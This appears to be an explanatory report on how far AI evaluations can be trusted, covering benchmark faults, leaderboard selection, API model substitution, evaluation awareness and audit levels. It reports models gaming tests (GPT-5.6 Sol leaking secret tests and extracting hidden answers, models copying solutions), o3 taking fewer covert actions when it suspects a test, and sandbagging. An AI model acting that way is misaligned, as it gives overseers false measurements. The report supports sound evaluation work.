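Once the harness is settled, a tester still has to decide what counts as a success. METR (2026) faced this decision in June, when it tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this isn't how long the model can keep running. METR times people on a set of software tasks, gives the same tasks to the model, and fits a curve to its successes and failures. The horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

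Sol often cheated. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had run in the same simple harness.

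| How METR treats detected cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discards the attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Far outside the range where METR trusts its tasks |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. Sol might have been able to do the work honestly even when it cheated, so marking those attempts as failures could understate its ability. METR also thinks the wording of the task and the prompts can change how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure partly reflects METR's instructions.

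If cheating counts as success, human completion times no longer measure the difficulty of what the model did. A task that takes an engineer 40 hours may have a bug that takes ten minutes to exploit, and a model that exploits the bug hasn't done 40 hours of engineering.

Discarding the attempts in which the model cheated left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The top of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding can also bias the estimate upward if a model cheats mostly when it's stuck, because it removes tasks the model would have failed.

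METR still concluded that Sol wasn't far beyond other leading models and couldn't fully automate AI research. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared with it. The conclusion may well be right, but the time-horizon test did little to support it. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* notes that the 11.3 hours would put Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. That number depends heavily on one scoring rule, which a reader who saw only the number in a chart wouldn't know.

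In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make high estimates more reliable, but they don't settle how to score a run in which the model cheats. In one of the open-ended tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. This scoring can't be automated, so the result depends on the judges.

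### Faulty questions

A model can also solve a problem correctly and be marked wrong. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. The model gets the project's code and a description of a bug, and has to write a fix that passes tests it can't see. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and 59.4% of the problems had serious faults.

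The most common fault was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. One problem was to add a feature to a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its tests imported a function named `get_annotation`. The description never mentioned that name, so a correct solution that gave the function a different name failed. Other tests checked for things the description hadn't requested. For example, a problem in a mathematics library described one bug, but its tests covered three.

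These faults lower scores. The 59.4% applies only to the 138 problems OpenAI picked for being hard, so it comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the whole set. If no model could pass those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%. The best model had reached 80.9%, so these faults would account for most of the gap between its score and 100%.

But models can pass almost impossible problems if they remember the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from a project's release notes. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the benchmark, and all three could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions.

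Flawed tasks and exposure to the test during training can together reverse a ranking. Suppose a test has 100 tasks, of which 80 are sound, 15 reject correct solutions and 5 accept incomplete ones. A model that solves 80% of the sound tasks scores 64 + 5 = 69, and one that solves 90% scores 72 + 5 = 77, so the real gap of 10 points shrinks to 8. If the weaker model has seen the 15 tasks that reject correct solutions in training and knows what their tests accept, it scores 84 and ranks above the stronger model.

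OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited that too later in the year. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final call, and judged 200 broken. Engineers reviewed them separately and judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the public tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. Both reviews covered only flagged tasks, so they would have missed any broken task that the filter hadn't flagged.

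Here too, a model can pass a broken task. The best model had passed 587 tasks (80.3%). If 30% were broken, about 512 were sound, so the model must have passed at least 75 broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this to be the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents put the figure at 4.1%.

The harness can also let answers leak in. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, dropped SWE-bench Pro after finding that some models copied solutions from a project's history of changes. A vendor's blog, Hyrax (2026), reports that Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0% in a test by the coding company Cursor, once Cursor blocked access to that history and restricted internet access. The blog's account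 is second-hand, and Cursor sells a rival model, though that model's score fell by a similar amount.

### The best of 27

A developer can also raise its published score by testing many versions of a model and reporting only the best result. Suppose it tests 27 equally good versions, each with a true success rate of 80%, on separate sets of 200 questions. The standard error of each score is 2.8 percentage points. On average, the highest of 27 independent scores is about 2.0 standard errors above the mean, so the developer can expect to report nearly 86% for a version that is no better than the rest. The expected gain grows slowly with the number of versions, from about 0.6 standard errors for two to 1.5 for ten and 2.2 for fifty.

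On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a prompt, gets answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site turns millions of these votes into a score for each model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) identified 27 private variants that Meta tested there before releasing Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Developers didn't have to publish the scores of the variants they dropped. The paper acknowledges that many of its researchers worked at Cohere, which also competes on the leaderboard.

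The Leaderboard Illusion submitted the same model to Chatbot Arena twice under different names. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models in between. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine in between. The paper's simulations are less convincing because its summary gives a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 variants, while its main text gives about 50 from testing 20.

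LMArena pointed out in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depended on a spread the researchers had simply picked, and that the scores of the two identical copies were within each other's margins of error. By its own calculation, 50 private tests with 3,000 votes each would add about 11 points, and the advantage would fade as new votes came in after release. It also argued that picking the best version is a legitimate use of a benchmark, and that its rules had been public since March 2024.

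LMArena is right about the simulation, but the margins of error don't resolve the main complaint, because a developer who picks the best of many variants benefits from luck within those margins. The identical copies had margins of about 21 points, which means a standard error of about 11. With margins that wide, the best of 27 equally good variants would gain about 21 points on average. More votes would reduce this gain.

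The reply's strongest point is about new votes. Because people keep voting on Chatbot Arena, a lucky score there moves back towards the model's true score, while a lucky score on a fixed set of questions stays the same until someone tests the model on new ones.

Developers also see what visitors ask during private testing, which may give them a second advantage. Singh and colleagues found that training a model on more Arena data raised its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena objected that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 questions and an AI judge, so the result doesn't show how much a model would gain on the real leaderboard.

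Singh and colleagues wanted a ban on withdrawing scores and a limit on private variants, for example three at a time, but the operators adopted neither. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated April 2026, still lets developers test several variants and see the results in private. The site now marks the score of a model it first tested anonymously as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and it keeps a public list of retired models. These changes remove much of the luck from the scores without showing how many variants a developer tried.

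An outsider who doesn't know how many hidden variants a developer tested can still calculate how many a model's lead would survive. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) provides a method. The result depends on how alike the variants are, because near-copies tend to get the same questions right, which leaves less room for one to come out ahead by luck. In the paper's examples, 27 related variants call for the same extra caution as 5 to 19 unrelated ones. The paper also checks 394 claims that one model beat the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a ranking of open models. Even assuming no hidden variants, 391 of the claims lacked statistical support.

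## Is the tested model the one the public uses?

A test score may not describe the product people can use now, although readers usually assume it does. The developer may have changed what it serves under the same name, or the model may have behaved differently when it detected the test.

### What a model name covers

A service uses a name such as GPT-4o to route requests, but the name doesn't identify a fixed piece of software. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) list what can change behind the name, including the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions that the provider adds to each conversation), the filters, the sampling settings, the hardware and the serving software. Providers can also serve different setups to different accounts or regions, for example when they try an update on some customers first.

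In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and users found that it had become unusually eager to agree with them. OpenAI reversed the change within four days. The model's name stayed the same throughout, so anyone who had tested it the week before couldn't know whether the results still applied. A model's answers can also change by accident. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's account of infrastructure bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025. The bugs went undetected for weeks and, at their worst, affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4.

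Brundage and colleagues list similar problems among the practical obstacles evaluators face. Overloaded providers swap in a weaker or quantized model without telling anyone. (Quantizing stores a model's weights with less precision, which makes the model cheaper to run and slightly changes its answers.) New reasoning settings appear without warning and break previously safe assumptions. Some API bugs show up only after a benchmark has been running for hours. The list is based partly on the evaluators' own experience and doesn't show how often these problems occur.

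Dated versions, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, are supposed to stay fixed. Ristea and Mavroudis checked this using `system_fingerprint`, a field that OpenAI's API returned with each answer. According to OpenAI, the field identified the configuration that produced the answer. Over two months in 2026, they sent the same prompt with the same settings 11,600 times to each of six model names. The dated versions each returned between 37 and 163 different fingerprints, and no fingerprint accounted for more than 18.8% of any model's answers.

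Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that the fingerprint field can't tie a test result to a particular system. That seems right, but the study doesn't show that any model's behaviour changed 37 times. OpenAI hasn't published exactly what the fingerprint depends on, and a move to another server might change it. OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and left it out of its newer API, so outsiders who want to know whether a model has changed have to study its answers.

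### The two-sample test

Models answer partly at random, so two different answers to the same question don't show that they came from different models. A tester has to collect many answers from each source and check whether the two sets differ more than chance would explain. Suppose a tester checks whether Heron has changed since last month using a single prompt that asks for the name of a colour.

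1. She collects answers from both sources with the same prompt and settings. Last month, Heron answered "blue" nine times out of ten. Today it does so three times out of ten.
2. She computes a distance between the two sets. Here she can use the gap between the shares of "blue", which is 60 percentage points.
3. She puts all 20 answers into one pile, deals them at random into two groups of ten, and computes the gap again. If Heron hasn't changed, the labels "last month" and "today" mean nothing, and any random deal is as likely as the real one.
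4. She repeats the shuffle thousands of times and counts how often it gives a gap of at least 60 points. That share is the p-value. In this example it is about 2%, so chance is a poor explanation.

If the counts had been eight and three, the shuffles would have produced a gap at least as large as the observed one about 7% of the time. A tester using the usual 5% threshold would then report no change, although there may well have been one.

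With longer answers, the tester can't count repeats, because a model hardly ever writes the same paragraph twice. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, solved this by lining up two answers and counting the positions where they have the same token or character. They average that count over pairs of answers from source A, over pairs from source B, and over pairs with one answer from each. The distance is

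distance = (average within A) + (average within B) − 2 × (average between A and B)

If A and B are the same source, answers from A resemble answers from B as much as they resemble other answers from A, and the distance between the two sets is near zero.

Gao and colleagues first tried the test on changes they made themselves. They asked five open models to continue 25 short Wikipedia extracts, then quantized the models or added a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the wording. With an average of ten answers per prompt and a 5% false-alarm rate, the test caught a median of 77.4% of the changes. It was much worse at detecting the mildest quantization. It also detected further training more than half the time after only 42 steps, even when the training was on code and the test used Wikipedia text.

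The researchers then tested 31 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve a model, from nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Meta publishes Llama's weights, so the researchers could run their own copies for comparison. To be fair to the companies, they failed an endpoint only if it differed from the model at each of two commonly accepted levels of precision. Eleven endpoints failed. Each audit cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

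A failed test shows that the answers differ, but not why they differ or whether they are worse. The distance between two endpoints' answers was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy on a coding test. One of the paper's three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses his role and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

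Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, looked for model changes that outsiders would miss. They trained classifiers to tell a quantized model's answers from the original's, but the classifiers did no better than chance. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either, because at best they gave only their family and maker. A two-sample statistical test also failed when only a fifth of the answers came from the quantized model, so it could miss a provider that switches models only at busy times.

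Quantization hardly changed the benchmark scores of larger models. A 70-billion-parameter Llama scored 78.2% on a broad knowledge test, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. A rater's score isn't misleading if substituting the quantized model wouldn't change it. But an 8-billion-parameter version fell from 20.4% to 15.2% on a mathematics test when quantized. Even when average accuracy barely changes, behavior the benchmark doesn't measure, such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, may change more.

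Honest providers can also fail these tests. When Cai and colleagues turned off random sampling and compared several services with their own copies of the same models, the outputs never matched exactly on 100 prompts. Differences in hardware and software were probably enough to cause this. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to separate honest differences from substitution. Its method assumes that an unusual setting shifts all the answers a little, while occasional substitution leaves most of them alone and adds a few that the advertised model would be very unlikely to write. The paper reports that this method detects low rates of substitution with few queries.

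### Closed models have no reference copy

Gao and colleagues could tell that an endpoint differed from Llama because they had a copy of Llama to compare it with. *DiFR* (2025), which compares their method with a later one based on ranking, describes both as checks against a trusted reference. Outsiders have no such reference for a closed model. They can compare the API with itself on an earlier date, or compare two accounts, regions or hosts, and a difference is good evidence of change or inconsistency. But they can't tell from it which version, if either, is the one described in the system card. Even if they find no difference, the service may have been running a model other than the one in the system card from the start.

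Resellers are easier to check, because the developer's own API can serve as the reference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) examined companies that resell access to well-known models. One charged the official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched the profile of GLM-4-9B, a small open model. According to a summary in *AgentProv* (2026), 45.8% of the 24 reseller endpoints in one part of that study failed an identity check. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) also uses reference endpoints for its checks, which cover models including Claude and GPT. These methods can expose a reseller, but they don't check the developer's API itself.

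Testers with access before release can also keep a set of answers from the version they tested and compare them with the public version's answers after launch. Ristea and Mavroudis say both auditors and users would want this. A match would be reassuring, but a mismatch would be harder to interpret, because the developer may have changed only a filter, and a tester who used a helpful-only model would expect the public one to answer differently.

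### Monitors, statements and secure hardware

A fingerprint monitor repeats the comparison on a schedule. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) built one, described in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, that sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline, using the same shuffling procedure. An ordinary test run hourly with a 5% threshold would raise about one false alarm a day, so the monitor adds up evidence over successive fingerprints and reports a change only when the total passes a threshold.

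In tests on models the researchers hosted themselves, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, quantization and new serving software with the first fingerprint after the change. It needed 18 fingerprints to detect a small change in temperature. In tests of commercial services in November 2025, it found Moonshot's own endpoint for its Kimi K2 model perfectly stable, while nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's version triggered an alert. A month later it flagged a change at another host, Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed. Leshin and colleagues were evaluating their own product, but Parasail's confirmation is independent evidence that the monitor can detect real events. It also shows that an alert may have an ordinary cause, such as a hardware failure.

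Chauvin and colleagues found a much cheaper way to detect a changed model. At a temperature of zero, a model normally gives its most probable token. For a few inputs, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and the model sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. Even a tiny change to the weights tends to break the tie. The method searches for such inputs by sending many very short texts three times each, records 50 answers to each of five of these inputs, and later requests three new answers to each. In tests on nine small open models, it scored a changed model as more likely to have changed than an unchanged one about 90% of the time, at an estimated cost of $2.20 a year for hourly checks. A version of Gao and colleagues' test came close, but at $67 a year.

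Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 commercial endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They could match one directly to a public changelog, in which Together AI had announced that it would redirect requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. The method has limits for auditors of frontier models. The researchers left out expensive endpoints. The method also needs to see the first thing a model writes, so it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, as developers of closed frontier models often do. It is also sensitive enough to detect a single step of further training, which may make no difference to any user.

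A developer could state which model it serves, either in a public log of changes or in a signed declaration that the released system is the one outsiders tested. Brundage and colleagues mention that developers have already given some evaluators private assurances about specific claims. Outsiders can't verify such a statement, but if a monitor detected a change in a week when the log showed none, the auditor could ask the developer about that specific discrepancy.

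Secure hardware would give stronger evidence. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a processor that can record which software and weights it has loaded, and sign each answer with a key tied to that record. An auditor who had tested one recorded configuration could later check that customers' answers came from the same one, without seeing the weights. The auditor would have to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Ristea and Mavroudis add that the method doesn't protect against a provider who controls the whole signing system, and that the infrastructure to use it at commercial scale doesn't exist yet.

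Running a model this way may slow it only slightly. When Cai and colleagues did so with 64 requests at once, the model produced 3% less text per second and took 16% longer to start answering. But they tested an 8-billion-parameter model on one chip, and the slowdown could be different for a frontier model spread over many chips.

| Check | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
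| The same API on two dates | That something changed | What changed, and whether it matters |
| A reseller against the developer's API | Whether their answers match | Whether the developer serves the model it names |
| The developer's label or statement | What the developer claims to serve | Whether the claim is true |
| Secure hardware | That an answer came from a recorded configuration | Whether that configuration is safe |

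### When a model recognises a test

Even if an auditor could prove that the tested and public models had identical weights and settings, the model might still act differently with customers. This problem, often called evaluation awareness, involves three separate claims, with evidence of very different strength: that a model may detect that it is being tested, that it may behave differently as a result, and that it may do badly on purpose.

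There is good evidence that models notice when they are being tested. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) cites the system cards of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Meta's Muse Spark, which all report that the model speculated about being in a test. Models can also notice without writing it down. When Anthropic examined the activations of Claude Mythos Preview, it found signs of unwritten awareness in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% where the model mentioned it. Using another method, which translates activations into text, Anthropic found unwritten awareness 16% of the time. The figures come from different methods, and nobody has an independent way to check which is closer to the truth.

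Models may also become more aware during training that they are being tested. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that a model mentioned more often that it was being tested as one experimental training run went on. This is only one run, and such mentions are an imperfect measure of awareness, since training can also change how freely a model comments on its situation.

The best evidence that noticing a test changes behaviour comes from the same joint project. The researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model and measured how often it then took covert actions, meaning actions it hid from the people it was working for. Removing the passages about being tested raised the rate from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. (The starting rates differ, presumably because the two experiments used different sets of runs.) Anthropic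 suppressed the internal signals linked to test awareness in Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and found some increase in certain kinds of bad behaviour.

These experiments are more convincing than a correlation alone because the researchers made the change themselves, and the o3 results were consistent whether they inserted suspicion or deleted it. But an inserted sentence may not affect the model the way its own suspicion would, and deleting a passage can also remove other considerations.

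The distortion from test awareness depends on both how often a model suspects a test and how much its behavior then changes. Suppose suspicion cuts the rate of covert actions from 24% to 13%, as it roughly did for o3, and the model suspects a test in 6.5% of runs, the share in which Mythos Preview was aware of being tested but didn't write it down. The measured rate would then be only about 0.7 points too low. If the model suspected a test every time, the measured rate would be 11 points too low, and the test would miss nearly half of the covert actions. This only illustrates the arithmetic, because the size of the effect and the frequency of suspicion come from different models. The frequency probably also varies a lot between tests, and an elaborate scenario that tempts the model to deceive someone may look more like a test than a question about a drug dose does.

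More trials of the same kind don't remove this distortion, because a run with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate only for requests like those in the test.

There is less evidence of deliberate underperformance, or "sandbagging". Apollo Research reports that since late 2024 it has observed deception in models such as o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, including strategic underperformance on tests of ability. This supports the claim that models can sandbag, but Apollo gives no rate, so it doesn't show how often sandbagging lowers a score in an ordinary evaluation.

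Sandbagging is also hard to identify from outside, because a wrong answer can look the same through an API whether the model can't solve the problem, the harness doesn't suit the model or the model is deliberately underperforming. Sandbagging can only make a model look weaker, so it is a reason to doubt low scores rather than high ones.

### Apollo's case for deeper access

Apollo Research argues that outside testers can no longer support strong claims about deception with black-box access alone. A deceptive model that recognises tests could look harmless in all of them. To measure how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, testers need to read or edit its reasoning or alter its activations, which an ordinary API doesn't allow. Apollo also expects more capable models to become better at hiding that they recognise a test, so reading the reasoning won't be enough for long.

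Apollo therefore asks for permission to fine-tune the model and for access to its full written reasoning, its activations, and versions with fewer safeguards. If a developer uses a tool internally to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested, Apollo wants outside testers to have an equivalent. More generally, it wants testers to have whatever access the developer's own evaluators relied on, unless the developer can show that the testers don't need it or that something else works as well.

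The request for equal access is the most persuasive part of Apollo's paper. Anthropic evidently thought the ordinary test results for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview needed this kind of check, and an outside tester who can't repeat it has to take the company's word for the result. Much of what Apollo wants doesn't require a copy of the weights, despite the "white-box" in the title. A developer could return the full reasoning through a private API and offer a setting that suppresses the model's awareness of being tested, although working directly on the activations would need tighter security. Evaluators embedded in the company may get some of this access.

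Apollo goes too far when it says evaluators must assume that awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box evaluation. The assumption is a sensible precaution in tests of deception, where a model has an obvious way to look better, but it is much less plausible when a hospital checks a model's arithmetic on drug doses. Apollo also expects activations to be harder than outputs to disguise through training, which may be true, but it offers no measurements. Its business is testing models for deception, so it would benefit from the access it recommends. AVERI, the institute where Miles Brundage works, co-wrote the piece and also campaigns for deeper audits.

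Testers who have only an API can still write the same task twice, once with obvious signs of a test and once as a customer might send it, and use the shuffling procedure to check whether the model behaves differently. If it does, the more artificial version is a poor guide to real use. If it doesn't, the model may behave the same whether or not it is being tested, or it may have recognised both versions as tests.

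## How much evidence should a published conclusion rest on?

Accountants state how confident they are in their conclusions about a company's books. In a full audit they aim for "reasonable assurance", which is high but not absolute confidence. They check the records against other evidence, such as letters from the company's bank, and conclude that the accounts give a fair picture. In a shorter review they aim only for "limited assurance". They mostly question managers and look for unusual figures, and conclude that they found nothing to suggest the accounts are wrong. The two conclusions can sound alike, so accountants have to state which kind of work they did.

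Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors of frontier AI use a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). A level describes the auditor's confidence, not the company's performance, so an auditor could in principle have high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

| Level | Duration | What the auditor gets | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of one system, with written reasoning, token scores and switchable filters; some internal documents; interviews with key staff | $300,000 to $600,000 |
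| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access to the main systems; samples of training and testing logs; records of computing use, decisions and incidents; interviews across departments | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data; continuous monitoring; authority to examine anything | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records from the hardware; short-notice inspections; several independent audit teams | Several million dollars a year |

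The paper calls its cost estimates very uncertain.

An AAL-1 audit can catch dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, such as writing working exploit code, and glaring gaps between a company's policies and its documents. But the auditor takes most of the company's statements on trust, and will probably miss abilities that need skilled elicitation, systems the company didn't mention, and anything it hid on purpose. The paper's example of an AAL-1 conclusion is that a three-week evaluation through an API "found no evidence" that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. Accountants use the same cautious wording for limited assurance.

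At AAL-2, auditors collect most of the evidence themselves. They rerun a sample of the company's own tests, look for deliberate underperformance, and check that the public model matches the one they examined. This can expose negligence, cherry-picked results, and staff who don't follow the written policy. Auditors might conclude that they reproduced the company's capability tests and confirmed that the company followed its own release procedure. They still assume that the samples are typical and that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, so they could miss a secret training run.

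AAL-3 auditors follow training runs and releases as they happen and compare them with the company's total use of computing power. A large secret run would leave a gap in those figures, so if the auditors find no gap, they can conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. The method fails if someone tampers with the monitoring equipment or if several parties collude.

AAL-4 is for cases where the auditor must assume that the company will cheat if it can. Processors would sign records of what they ran, inspectors would arrive unannounced, and whistleblowers could earn rewards. An auditor could then tell whether a company had kept to limits on training its models for dangerous abilities, even if the company had tried to evade them. Brundage and colleagues think the United States and China might need AAL-4 to verify an agreement on AI safety. It could still miss a completely new method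 of evasion.

The paper recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it described AAL-3 as at least very difficult and AAL-4 as infeasible. METR's later employee-level access at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1.

The higher levels cover the whole company because a tester can be right about one model and still give a misleading picture of its developer. The company may have given a business partner a preview version with weaker safeguards. Or it may secure its weights poorly even though it guards its API well, so a thief could run the model without safeguards. An AAL-1 conclusion applies to one system and to the company's procedures as they affected that system.

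### Most unsolicited tests fall below AAL-1

Even AAL-1, the lowest level on the scale, assumes much more access than a customer account provides. Auditors get several versions of the model, its written reasoning, filters they can switch on and off, and interviews with staff. Benchmark organisations, academics and journalists who test a model after release mostly lack this access, so they mostly work below AAL-1, however good their tests are.

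Findings from auditors with little access can still be useful. The scale ties confidence to access, which makes sense for reassuring conclusions. An auditor who reports finding nothing has to show that she could have found something, so a low level on the scale, or none, is a good reason to doubt a clean result. The scale works less well for alarming conclusions, because a failure that anyone with a $20 subscription can reproduce shouldn't be dismissed on the basis of the auditor's level.

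### Access Levels for the EU Code of Practice

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act, tells developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access without explaining what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues propose three Access Levels to fill the gap, each building on the one before.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
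|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box access to several versions, including a helpful-only one, with written reasoning and switchable filters | The system prompt, sensitive topics in the training data, details of safeguards, and brief statements about internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Adds fine-tuning, token probabilities and the filters' responses | Adds tool settings and a detailed description of internal test methods | At least 20 business days |
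| AL3 | Adds activations, custom training methods and direct access to the filters | Adds a breakdown of the training data, full internal reports and the thresholds at which filters act | More than 20 business days |

The Code recognises three standards of access: "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues match these to AL1, AL2 and AL3, but acknowledge that others could read the Code differently.

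The brief statements at AL1 can offer very little evidence. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings didn't contradict the company's internal results. METR learned from this that OpenAI knew of no conflict, but not how well OpenAI had run its own tests.

Practice has fallen short of even AL1. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Charnock and colleagues read the Code as requiring 20 business days for most evaluations and knew of no developer that had given outsiders more. With three weeks or less, testers usually can't design new tests or rerun ones that failed. Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 testers as having too little time for either, but inconsistently give them the same 20-day minimum that they elsewhere consider long enough for both.

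The Access Levels and the Assurance Levels measure different things, despite their similar names. An Access Level describes only the access the developer gave, so an incompetent tester could have AL3 access and learn very little. An Assurance Level also takes into account what the auditor did with the access. The two scales also group types of access differently. AAL-1 includes the model's numerical scores for possible next tokens, while Charnock and colleagues include token probabilities only from AL2. A report that claims "level 1" without naming the scale and listing the access is therefore ambiguous.

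### What published reports leave out

Readers can't judge how much evidence a conclusion rests on unless the report describes that evidence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a template for reporting this information and uses it to score 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025. A report got 2 points for covering a type of context fully, 1 for covering it minimally and 0 for leaving it out.

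| Type of context | What the report should state | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Auditor identity | The auditors' expertise and background | 0.75 |
| Scope | The system, the purpose of the evaluation, and when the findings expire | 1.25 |
| Method | How the tests worked and how to interpret the scores | 1.15 |
| Access and resources | The auditors' access to the model, computing power, time and money | 0.35 |
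| Integrity | Who chose the auditors and who paid them | 0.15 |
| Review | Who checked the work, and how readers can report errors | 1.10 |

Under the template, auditors should also justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limitations of their work. Most reports mentioned limitations, but often in general terms that had little to do with the particular tests.

Only 7 of the 20 reports gave any information about access and resources, and none got full marks for it. Thirteen of the 20 were developers' own papers or model cards. The rest came from Apollo, METR and UK AISI, and all of them scored zero for integrity. Only three reports, all developers' papers, scored any points for integrity, and they mostly described their arrangements with people who took the tests for comparison, not with the evaluators.

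These scores measure how much a report discloses, not how good the evaluation was. A report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed it and explaining why. The sample is also small and ends in early 2025, so it doesn't include METR's October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, which disclosed more. Disclosing more also takes time, and Staufer and colleagues recognise that this may be hard for small teams on short deadlines.

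AEF-1 tries to settle much of this before testing starts. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations. Charnock and colleagues quote its aim as setting "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations. Under AEF-1, the developer should give the evaluator enough access to assess the property in question. Where relevant, this access includes the system prompt, information about training, internal test results and known weaknesses. If customers can fine-tune the model, the evaluator should be able to as well.

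According to Brundage and colleagues, the AEF-1 standard protects evaluators' freedom to choose their own methods and criteria for success. It also covers disclosure of who the evaluators are, their possible conflicts of interest, and any limits on their access or on what they may publish. AEF-1 is a standard for working conditions, so a test can meet it and still support only a weak conclusion. People can also easily disagree about what counts as "enough access" for a given test.

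### Rewriting "the model is safe for release"

Suppose the team that tested Heron had three weeks with a private API and wants to publish the sentence "The model is safe for release." This claims far more than they know. "Safe" covers every risk, including those they never tested. "The model" could mean any version of Heron. "For release" is a decision about how much risk is acceptable, which no test result can settle. A statement that their work does support might look like this:

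> From 2 to 20 March 2026, we tested the version of Heron dated 27 February to see whether it could help a beginner break into computer networks. We used a private API that let us read the model's reasoning and switch off its filters, but we had no helpful-only version and no access to training data or internal test results. We gave Heron a command line and a web browser, spent two days improving our prompts on separate practice tasks, and allowed ten attempts at each of 40 test tasks. Before testing, we had decided that solving two hard tasks would call for a longer study. Heron solved 19 of the 28 easier tasks and none of the 12 hard ones. We found no evidence that this version can carry out hard attacks, but our sample is small, and Heron could still solve up to 22% of such tasks. We did not test biology, manipulation, attempts to escape human control, or other kinds of cyberattack. This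 finding expires on 30 September 2026, or earlier if the developer changes Heron's weights, filters or tools.

The 22% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate after zero successes in 12 tasks (1 − 0.05^(1/12) is about 0.22), calculated as for any clean run. It assumes the tasks are independent and typical of hard attacks. A reader who saw only "none of the hard tasks" would probably think the evidence was much stronger.

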